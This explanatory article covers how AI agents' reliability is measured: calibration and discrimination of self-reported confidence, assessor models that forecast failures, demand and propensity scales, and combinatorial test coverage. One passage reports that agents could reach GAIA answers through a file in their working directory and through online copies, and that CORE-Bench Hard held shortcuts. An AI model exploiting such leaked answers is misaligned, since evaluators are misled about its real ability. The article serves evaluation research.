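ECE stands for expected calibration error, and a score of zero is perfect. B is the number of groups (Princeton uses ten), n is the number of attempts in group b, and N is the total number of attempts. ȳ is the success rate in the group, and c̄ is the average confidence.

For discrimination, testers take every possible pair of one success and one failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half:

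$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}+\tfrac12\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_{\text{succ}}\times n_{\text{fail}}}$$

The denominator is the number of successes multiplied by the number of failures. The name is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a term from radar. A score of 1 means the system was more confident in every success than in any failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

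The Brier score, which is sensitive to both properties, squares the gap between each stated confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and takes the average:

$$\text{Brier loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i-y_i\right)^2$$

Suppose agents A and B each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks. Agent A reports 80% confidence every time. Agent B reports 95% confidence on 80 of the tasks and succeeds on 76 of them, then reports 20% on the other 20 and succeeds on four. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each agent's success rate at each confidence level equals the confidence it reported.

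| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier loss | 0.16 | 0.07 |

With 80 successes and 20 failures, there are 1,600 pairs of one success and one failure. Agent A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Agent B ranks 1,216 pairs correctly (76 confident successes × 16 doubtful failures), ties on 368 and ranks 16 incorrectly. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so agent B's AUROC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875. Agent A's Brier loss is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, which averages 0.16. Agent B's losses total 7 over the 100 tasks, which averages 0.07.

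A supervisor who has time to check only 20 tasks will find 16 of agent B's 20 failures by reviewing the 20 tasks on which it reported 20%, but only about four of agent A's failures by reviewing 20 tasks at random.

The agents' scores depend on how ties are counted. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper leaves ties out, which would give agent A a score of 0 and agent B 0.76. Princeton's *Methodology* counts each tie as half, as in the table. Princeton also subtracts the calibration error and the Brier loss from 1, so that a higher score is better on every measure.

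Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If an agent is always 30 points too confident, its operator can subtract 30 points without changing the ranking of tasks. Such an adjustment doesn't help with agent A, because its confidence scores don't rank the tasks.

### What the agents' confidence was worth

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying which tasks they will get wrong.

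The trends started from a low point on τ-bench, where all the agents were badly overconfident, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models. The researchers also tested whether accuracy would rise if an operator kept only the answers with the highest confidence. On τ-bench, this worked no better than keeping answers at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models did modestly better than random, but this ability wasn't improving. Opus 4.7 was also the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

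AUROC on the leaderboard ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate of the 15 agents completes 80% of its tasks but has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in predicting which tasks it will fail. It still gets 0.81 for predictability, because Princeton uses the Brier score for that dimension and rare failures keep the loss low. The combined score therefore hides this weakness.

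Using an agent's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would, by the leaderboard's figures, give better predictions than the agent's own forecasts for 12 of the 15 agents. For the most accurate agent, this method would score 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the agent's own forecasts. The comparison slightly favours the overall rate, which comes from test results the agents did not have. But an operator who has run the tests also has that rate, and in most cases would do better to use it than the agent's own forecasts.

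Later work with stronger models found the opposite error, underconfidence. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded on 93% of attempts but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. None of the five agents appeared to distinguish successes from failures better than random guessing. That finding is less certain than the gap between confidence and success rate, because there were few failures, about 14 per agent if they were spread evenly.

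Together, the studies give no reason to assume that a new model will be either overconfident or overcautious, so an assessor has to measure which way it errs on the specific task.

### Asking before the act

In Princeton's study, the agent reports its confidence after it has finished the task. If it has already paid a refund to the wrong customer, a confidence of 30% can help someone find the mistake but can't prevent it. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, says that the phrasing of the prompt can manipulate self-reported confidence. Princeton's prompt tells the agent to consider whether it met any errors, which could well lead it to lower its confidence after a failed command that did no harm.

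Rabanser and colleagues defend the method as the only one available to ordinary users of the leading models. Companies don't usually reveal a model's internal calculations, training a separate predictor requires labelled data, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay. These are good reasons to use self-reports, but not to wait until the end to ask for them, since anyone who can prompt an agent afterwards can also prompt it beforehand.

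Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried both. They took 100 software repair tasks and asked a second copy of the same model to estimate the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished repair. The estimates after the event were far too high:

| Model | Average estimate afterwards | Actual success rate | AUROC before | AUROC after |
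|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, the copy was slightly better at distinguishing repairs that would succeed from those that would fail before the attempt than after seeing the finished code, even though it had less information beforehand. The differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the copy first estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair needed an exact name that the model had no way to look up. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

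Asking for confidence estimates during the work was no more useful. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, by about as much on successful attempts as on failures. Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration.

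*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated, in advance, its success rate on 1,140 short programming tasks, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence, and recommends using confidence scores to rank tasks but not treating them as probabilities until they have been recalibrated.

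An agent's estimate of its own consistency can't replace repeating the task. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a data analysis and estimated how often a repeat would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the results of actual repeats at 0.34 when the data contained a genuine effect and 0.18 when there was none.

### Narrow tests and wrong answer keys

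Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, are a small sample of what agents do. The reviewer on PREreview points out that both benchmarks are general-purpose and neither represents medicine, law or finance, where mistakes do more harm. The 26 airline tasks are an especially small sample. An agent that succeeds on 80% of them fails on about five, so its discrimination score depends heavily on those five. Repeating each task five times gives a better estimate of consistency but adds no new kinds of failure.

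Errors in the answer key especially distort measured calibration. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and reports 90% confidence on each. If errors in the key cause ten of the correct answers to be marked wrong, the measured success rate falls to 80% and a perfectly calibrated agent appears overconfident by ten points. Rabanser and colleagues saw this effect when they compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 checked ones. Predictability improved for almost every agent on the checked tasks, mostly because calibration improved. Consistency did not generally improve, as expected, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is perfectly consistent even if all five are marked wrong.

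Leaked answers can inflate an agent's results. While preparing the final version, the Princeton team found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in their working directory and through online copies of the benchmark. File names also revealed which benchmark it was. The team closed these routes and corrected faults that had made some tasks impossible, such as a missing component for reading spreadsheets. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20 in CORE-Bench Hard, and say that many were found only once agents were good enough to reach them.

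### Would a more capable model make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy is enough only if it eliminates failures entirely. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and a constant confidence of 100% would be perfectly calibrated. They add that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that people keep designing harder ones. When agents do sometimes fail, two with equal accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can find and avoid their failures.

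Their results support the reply so far. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The average gives equal weight to three quite different things. The reviewer on PREreview questions this choice and the researchers themselves call it subjective, so the separate scores are better evidence than the average. The researchers leave safety out of the average because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe.

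The objection is stronger for consistency than for discrimination. An agent whose average success rate is *a* can't have a true consistency score below (2*a* − 1)², because a high average leaves little room for results to vary. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Discrimination has no such minimum. An agent that succeeds on 99 tasks in 100 can still have an AUROC of 0.5. Its operator would then have to check all 100 tasks to be sure of finding the failure.

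## Can an outside observer predict where a system will fail?

If an agent's own confidence gives no useful warning of failure, an operator can train a second model to predict when the agent will fail. Researchers call this model an assessor, though the field also uses that word for people. The model learns from a record of the agent's past tasks and their outcomes, so a regulator or customer can build one without seeing the agent's code.

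For the bridge drone, the record would be the log of its 400 trial flights. The engineers list what they knew before each take-off, such as the wind speed, the type of bridge and the time of day, and mark whether the inspection succeeded. They then fit a statistical model that turns these conditions into a probability of success. They keep some flights out of the training data and use them to check the forecasts, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. In service, the operator enters the conditions before each flight and cancels it if the probability is too low. The log contains only 20 failures, though, so coincidences could distort the forecasts. If six of the failures happened to fall on a Tuesday, for example, the model may give too low a probability of success for Tuesday flights.

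An assessor can use information that the system never receives. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests including other systems' results, because a weaker system may well fail at a task that a stronger one failed. The paper also says that checking a finished output is easier than predicting its quality, especially for safety. A filter can check a chatbot's finished reply and block it before the user reads it, but a drone's landing can't be blocked once it has happened.

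### Rejecting the riskiest fifth

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and fails on 100 of them, an error rate of 10%. An assessor ranks the tasks by risk beforehand, and the operator gives the riskiest 200 to a person instead. If those 200 include 60 of the 100 failures, the system fails on 40 of the remaining 800 tasks, so its error rate falls to 5%. But the person also has to do 140 tasks that the system would have got right.

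In general, if a system's error rate is e, and rejecting a share r of the tasks removes a share c of the failures, the error rate on the remaining tasks is:

$$e'=e\,\frac{1-c}{1-r}$$

Rejecting tasks at random makes c equal to r on average, which leaves the error rate at 10%. A better assessor rejects more of the failures. The table shows roughly how much the operator gains at different levels of discrimination, assuming that the risk scores for successes and failures follow separate bell curves of equal width.

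| Assessor's AUROC | Failures among the 200 rejected tasks | Error rate on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.69 | 41 | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 0.84 | 65 | 4.4% |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the accepted tasks against the share of tasks rejected. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to score a language model and its assessor as a pair. An operator can set a maximum error rate and see how many tasks each pair must reject to stay below it.

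Scoring them as a pair matters because the less accurate model can be the better choice, as the gust-prone drone could be with its wind gauge. Suppose the error rate must stay below 5%. A model that fails on 10% of tasks without any pattern can't meet that limit. A model that fails on 15% can meet it by skipping the riskiest 30% of tasks, if those contain four-fifths of its failures, because its error rate on the rest is about 4.3%.

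*PredictaBoard* tested 41 language models in 492 model-assessor pairs, or 12 assessors per model. The assessors' results were weak, and were worse on data unlike their training data. The assessors were simple baselines for other researchers to improve on, so the results don't show how well a better assessor could do.

### Rating what a task demands

An assessor that learns from the wording of questions may learn patterns in one benchmark that don't hold in another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to avoid this by describing what each question demands. Their study first appeared in March 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

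The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating questions, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven rate how much a question requires general abilities such as logical reasoning, five rate how much it requires knowledge in particular areas, and the other two rate how unusual it is and how much work it involves. A logic puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer at each extra level, so roughly one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 4. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones.

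GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. The team then gave all the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale by fitting a curve of this kind:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here b is the level of demand, θ is the model's ability and a sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, the model has a 50% chance of success. The researchers used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring, to stop other demands from distorting the curve.

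One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% right on a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Both sets are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so a reader who knew only one score would have badly misjudged the other. Ability is also more stable than a percentage score, because adding many hard questions to a test lowers a model's score but should not change its estimated ability.

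Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each language model to forecast its individual answers. Each assessor was a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and its only input was the 19 numbers for each question. They compared this method with a small language model trained on the full text of the questions, and with a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the words. The table gives the AUROC for each method, averaged over the 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

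| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, demand ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than the full text did. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the study's co-authors, describes the gain over the text-based assessor as mainly better calibration. On new benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.04 with demand ratings and 0.12 with full text. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the demand-based assessor took about four seconds per language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the text-based one.

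These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The researchers removed questions with doubtful answer keys and those on which two automatic graders disagreed. This makes the research cleaner, but people often ask ambiguous questions. The battery also contains few agent tasks, in which a system takes many steps and its surroundings respond.

Another limitation is that none of the 15 language models is newer than early 2025. Zhou and colleagues' first version (2025) shows that discrimination fell more from new tasks to new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than for the others. AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, but only from 0.85 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute part of the weakness to a shortage of very hard questions. A stronger model would fail on even fewer of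 the existing questions, so an assessor would have fewer failures to learn from.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), an early follow-up, replaces the scales' rule of thumb about how many people could answer a question with estimates for the world population. The estimates start from people's recorded success on each question, and a language model adjusts them for who took the test.

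### Does the system itself know more?

Simple outside predictors can often match or beat a language model's own forecasts of where it will fail, even though the model has access to far more information about its own workings. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested a deliberately crude classifier that counts words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in a model's reasoning about its confidence. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier matched or beat the model's own confidence score.

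A model's internals may still contain information that helps predict where it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, from just before it begins to answer. The classifiers could predict success on mathematics and programming problems from these numbers alone. An outside body can do this only if the developer gives it access to the model's internals, and for most commercial models it would have to rely on the record of results.

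Even a very short record of past performance can help predict future scores. In *RPRA* (2026), a "report card" listing a model's most common past score on each dataset helped small models predict, before answering, how a judge model would score their answers.

### Traffic signs

There is less time to decide whether to trust the software in a self-driving car than in a chatbot. *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Martí-Pérez, 2025) describes an assessor that forecasts how well a traffic-sign detector will do on each camera image. The forecast uses the type of scene, indirect measures of the surroundings and signals from the detection model. The car could then flag a risky image before the detector has processed it.

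This is early work, part of a doctoral project with the carmaker Renault. It extends the assessor method from language to vision, for one fixed detector. The abstract gives no figures for how many bad frames the assessor catches or how many good ones it flags by mistake, and a safety case would need both. Martí-Pérez plans to move from forecasts about whole frames to forecasts about single objects. This matters because a detector that finds nine out of ten signs may do well on the frame even if the one it misses is a stop sign. He also plans to use reports of real disengagements, in which the automated system hands over control or a human driver takes over.

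A rejection rule also needs a fallback for the frames it flags. An office worker can take over a rejected document, but a moving car needs an immediate alternative, such as slowing down or relying on a map. The benefit of the warning depends on how safe that fallback is.

### Can people tell what a model will get right?

Most users have no assessor and rely on their own sense of what a model can do. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested this sense on models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. The models made fewer errors on tasks that people considered easy, but no tasks were easy enough that people could trust the answers without checking, and people who checked often overlooked errors.

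Newer studies disagree about how useful human judgement is for predicting failure. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were more accurate on predictions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to make without running the experiment, and these ratings were a better guide to accuracy than the models' own reports. However, this trend across groups of tasks gives much less certainty about any single task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people judge to be difficult. That study covers mathematics and programming, so the two studies may disagree because of their subjects as much as their methods.

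*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, which is more worrying because people who feel surer without being right more often will probably check less. The study covered only predictions of what the model would answer, not of whether the answer would be correct.

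Their accuracy also varied widely with the type of question. They predicted 82% of the answers correctly without any explanation when the follow-up changed a quantity or degree, but only 36% when it reversed an assumption in the original question. A user's sense of knowing how a chatbot behaves may therefore come from the kinds of question whose answers are easy to predict.

### Inputs that are new to both

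An assessor learns from the same tests that reviewers use to judge the system, so it lacks data on any conditions those tests leave out. If the bridge drone has never flown in fog, neither its software nor the assessor has data from flights in fog. The assessor therefore has the least basis for a warning in the conditions where the operator would most want one.

On new benchmarks, the word-code assessor had an average AUROC of 0.48, and only 0.40 for GPT-4o. An AUROC below 0.5 means that an assessor tends to rank failures as safer than successes. In the example of 1,000 tasks, rejecting the 200 that an assessor with an AUROC of 0.40 rated riskiest would raise the error rate on the rest from 10% to about 11%. Rejecting 200 tasks at random would, on average, leave it at 10%.

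Systems also perform worse on unfamiliar data, sometimes when little appears to have changed. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained a sign detector on one collection of driving data and tested it on another recorded with identical sensors. Its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.38. An assessor trained on the first collection might have kept predicting the earlier level of performance.

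The two kinds of decline compound each other. Suppose that, on unfamiliar tasks, the system fails on 200 out of 1,000 instead of 100, and the 200 tasks rated riskiest contain only 40% of the failures instead of 60%. The other 800 tasks, which the operator thought were safe, now include 120 failures instead of 40. Their error rate triples from 5% to 15%, while the system's overall error rate only doubles.

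None of these studies directly measures how often a system and its assessor go wrong on the same input. Developers could test this by keeping a whole condition, such as all the wet flights, out of the assessor's training data, then counting the failed flights that the assessor had rated likely to succeed. Holding out a random tenth of the flights would not test the same thing, because the assessor would still have trained on many wet flights.

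Zhou and colleagues expect forecasts on new benchmarks to become as good as on familiar ones if the training questions cover enough combinations of demands. They haven't yet tested this, and it depends on the scales capturing whatever makes the new tasks hard. The demand ratings can also be wrong, because a language model produces them for each new question. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the rater, the forecasts got moderately worse.

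A cautious operator can also reject any task unlike those in the record, whatever the assessor forecasts. This protects against failures in unfamiliar conditions such as fog, but it means rejecting many tasks that the system would have done well.

### Failure and harm

A forecast of success gives no information about how bad a failure would be. Suppose the drone has a 10% chance of failing over a quiet river and a 2% chance of failing over a motorway. An operator who rejects flights by their chance of failure will cancel the one over the river first. To take severity into account, the operator needs a separate estimate of the harm H that a failure would cause, and should cancel when the expected harm is greater than the cost C of cancelling:

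$$(1-\hat p)\,H>C$$

Suppose a crash in the river does 1 unit of harm, a crash on the motorway does 100 and a cancellation does half a unit. If p̂, the forecast chance of success, is 0.9 over the river and 0.98 over the motorway, the expected harm of flying is 0.1 over the river and 2 over the motorway. The operator should fly over the river and cancel the motorway flight. *PredictaBoard* leaves measures weighted by harm for later work, so a high score there doesn't mean that a pair of model and assessor avoids the worst failures.

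Engineers could instead train an assessor to forecast harm directly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that predicts whether a prompt will lead its model to produce unsafe content and refuses the prompt if so. A company can collect thousands of offensive replies to train an assessor on, but it will have few or no records of fatal accidents to use in the same way.

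Some harmful behaviour also has little to do with how difficult a task is. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the demand scales to propensities, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering questions without knowing the answer. More ability is always better, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their model therefore multiplies two curves, one for each side:

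$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

The symbol σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for ability, but θ is now the strength of the propensity. The limits bₗ and bᵤ are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the result so that the best possible value is 1. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the last. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

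Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than either alone. However, the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards each tendency, and they used easy questions so that lack of ability would not obscure the effect. An operator would need to predict much weaker tendencies, on harder tasks, in a system that nobody had deliberately pushed towards them.

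## How is coverage measured, and what does integrated testing add?

An outside predictor is weakest in conditions that nobody has tested, so its users need to know which conditions those are. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". The spectrum includes combinations of conditions, such as wet concrete at dusk, and testing is adequate when it samples them thoroughly. Understanding a condition takes more than testing it once. After one flight in the rain, the bridge drone's engineers still know very little about how the drone flies in it.

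Repeating a test doesn't add coverage. If the company sends the drone to the same dry bridge 100 times in a light breeze, the engineers learn how much its performance varies there, but they cover no more conditions than they would with one flight.

Tests can cover all of a program's code but few of the inputs it might receive. Aviation engineers use a strict form of code coverage, modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue that this measure doesn't suit neural networks, where the inputs are what matter. They doubt that even perfect code coverage reveals much about how a system responds to rare inputs. NIST suggests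 that measuring input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system's tests are adequate, because code-based measures don't apply to many AI components.

### Counting combinations

To measure coverage of the inputs, testers choose factors, such as wind and light, and divide each into levels. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of levels that appear in a set of data:

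$$CC^{t}(D)=\frac{|D^{t}|}{|\mathcal U^{t}|}$$

Here t is the number of factors in each combination, 𝒰ᵗ is the set of combinations that could occur, and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set.

The result depends heavily on t. The highways authority in the drone example had three levels of wind, three types of bridge, dry or wet weather, and day or dusk. The company's 400 flights, all in dry daylight, can score anything from 25% to 80%:

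| What the testers count | Possible | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Pairs | 37 | 22 | 59% |
| Triples | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Full combinations of all four factors | 36 | 9 | 25% |

With only 36 full combinations, the authority could ask for flights in all of them, but most autonomous systems have too many combinations to test each one. The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone, not counting terrain, traffic and enemy actions, and estimates that the possible conditions could easily number in the billions or trillions.

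Even ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, full combinations. At one flight every ten minutes, testing them all would take about 20 years without a break. There are far fewer combinations of two or three factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of levels each, or 720 in total, and 120 triples with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 in total.

A single flight covers 45 of the 720 pairs, because it has one level of every factor. Covering all the pairs therefore takes at least 16 flights. With ten four-level factors, 16 flights can't cover every pair, but about 30 well-chosen flights can. The company could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs after flying about 0.003% of the possible combinations of all ten factors.

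### What covering every pair establishes

Suppose the drone's software contains a fault that always appears when strong wind and a steel bridge are present together. A set of tests that covers every pair of conditions will include that pair and reveal the fault. Such testing is worthwhile for conventional software because most failures come from a few interacting conditions. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) attributes a majority of failures to such interactions, and Cody and colleagues say nearly all.

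Testing every pair of conditions does not guarantee triggering faults that need three. Thirty flights can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 three-condition combinations, so more than half remain untested. Kuhn and colleagues note that accidents can involve several conditions at once, as when a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

Faults in learned components are also harder to find because they may not appear every time. Suppose the crack detector fails on one flight in five when the concrete is wet and the sun is low. In a set of 30 flights, each pair of conditions occurs about twice on average, and there is a 64% chance that the detector works on both flights. The company would need 14 flights with wet concrete and low sun to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating tests therefore helps, provided that the testers repeat many different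 combinations rather than just one.

Researchers have also used combinations to compare the data a model learned from with the data it meets later. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this. In the form that Cody and colleagues use, it is the share of combinations in one dataset, B, that are missing from another, A:

$$\text{SDCC}=1-\frac{N_{AB}}{N_B}$$

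SDCC stands for set difference combinatorial coverage. N_B is the number of combinations in B, and N_AB is the number that appear in both datasets. If the drone's crack detector were trained only on photographs from the dry daylight flights and then used in all 36 conditions, it would encounter 37 pairs, 15 of them new. The score would be 15/37, or 41%, and unlike with ordinary coverage, a lower score is better.

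Cody and colleagues tested whether gaps of this kind are associated with errors. They trained a neural network on 9,000 images of upright handwritten digits, then tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether that digit normally has a closed loop, how dark the image was, and where it fell on a map of image types produced by a second neural network. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its factor values had appeared in the training data. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

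| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Share of all errors that fell on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | about 93% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | about 93% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | about 75% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | about 65% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so a tester who wants hard cases should start with those. But most of the errors were on covered images, because there were many more covered images than uncovered ones. At 90 degrees, the network misread four-fifths of the covered images, even though it had seen all of their pairs before.

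A single coverage score for a whole dataset was a poor guide to accuracy. At both 15 and 75 degrees of rotation, 7% of the pairs in the rotated images were missing from the training data, but accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75. Accuracy did fall as the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose from 4% to 28%. That measure is an odd choice for a safety assessor, because it counts what the new conditions leave out and ignores anything they add.

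The correlation between coverage and error also depended on the choice of factors. It disappeared when the researchers left out the map of image types, because rotating a digit hardly affects the other factors. Coverage can only reflect changes that affect at least one of the chosen factors. If the angle of the sun isn't a factor, for example, the drone's tests can reach 100% coverage without a single flight into low sun.

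A simple count also treats a pair as covered if it appears only once in 10,000 training photographs, though one example may have no effect on what the model learns. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how often each combination appears. In the pilot study, performance could rise or fall as the data became more uneven, and adding data did not necessarily help.

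NIST (2021) presented its measures of coverage difference as research tools and left the question of which were useful for assurance to later work. The digit experiment supports using them to find gaps and hard test cases, but gives little support for using a coverage percentage to predict accuracy.

### Scenarios, expected use and neurons

A list of conditions leaves out the order and timing of events. The drone may cope with gusts and passing lorries separately, but hit the pier if a gust arrives just as it backs away from a lorry. Testers can instead list such scenarios and report the share they have run. The Department of Defense notes that different distances, quantities and timings are in effect different inputs.

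The coverage percentage depends on how the list's author divides up the scenarios. Suppose the company has run 40 of 50 scenarios, or 80%. If a reviewer splits each of the ten untested scenarios into five more precise ones, coverage falls to 40 of 90, or 44%, even though the testing hasn't changed. Scenario tests can reveal timing faults that a table of conditions would miss, but Cody and colleagues used still images, so we can't tell from their results how many. The Department also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers search systematically for weaknesses. This may find more faults per test than working through a list, but the tests aren't a representative sample because testers concentrate on areas where failures seem likely.

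Coverage weighted by expected use counts each condition according to how often it is likely to occur in operation. The company's dry daylight flights scored 80% on this measure. Testing conditions in proportion to their use tends to find the faults that users would encounter most often. This approach is poor at finding rare dangers, because a condition that occurs on one flight in 1,000 adds only 0.1 percentage points to the score.

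Weighting by harm as well as frequency corrects this. Suppose 5% of inspections are over motorways, where a crash does 100 times as much harm as elsewhere, and the company has tested everywhere except the motorways. Weighted by frequency alone, its coverage is 95%. Multiplying each weight by the harm of a crash gives 0.95 for the tested places and 5 for the motorways, so coverage falls to 0.95/5.95, or 16%. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) applies a similar idea less formally by requiring testers to assess risk before deciding how much to test.

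Other researchers measure coverage inside the neural network. A network contains many simple units, called neurons, that each produce a number for every input. Testers can divide each neuron's normal range into bands and count how many bands the test images reach, or they can count combinations of active neurons. Cody and colleagues name DeepGauge and DeepCT as methods that work on a network's internal layers. These methods need access to those layers, which customers often lack.

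Neuron coverage is of doubtful use for finding ordinary faults. According to Cody and colleagues, Li and colleagues criticised it because it doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs and because sorting values into bands favours adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a network fail. Cody and colleagues say their digit experiment refutes the claim about natural inputs. But they measured coverage of image features, whereas DeepGauge and DeepCT measure activity inside the network. Their result therefore supports input coverage but leaves the criticism of neuron coverage largely unanswered.

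### Sharing test data

Developers and operational testers can save money by sharing flights through integrated testing. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), each group still analyses the shared data and reports its conclusions independently. *DoD Instruction 5000.98*, which has replaced the earlier instruction's rules on operational testing, adds that a shared test must still serve its original purpose for the developer.

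Suppose the company's engineers plan a week of flights in strong wind to find out when the drone loses its position. The authority's testers could ask the company to use ordinary operators and send the crack reports to working bridge engineers. The company would still learn about the effects of wind, and the authority would learn whether its staff can use the drone. If one of the company's engineers adjusted the software mid-flight, though, that flight would be useful only to the company, because its engineers won't be there in normal service.

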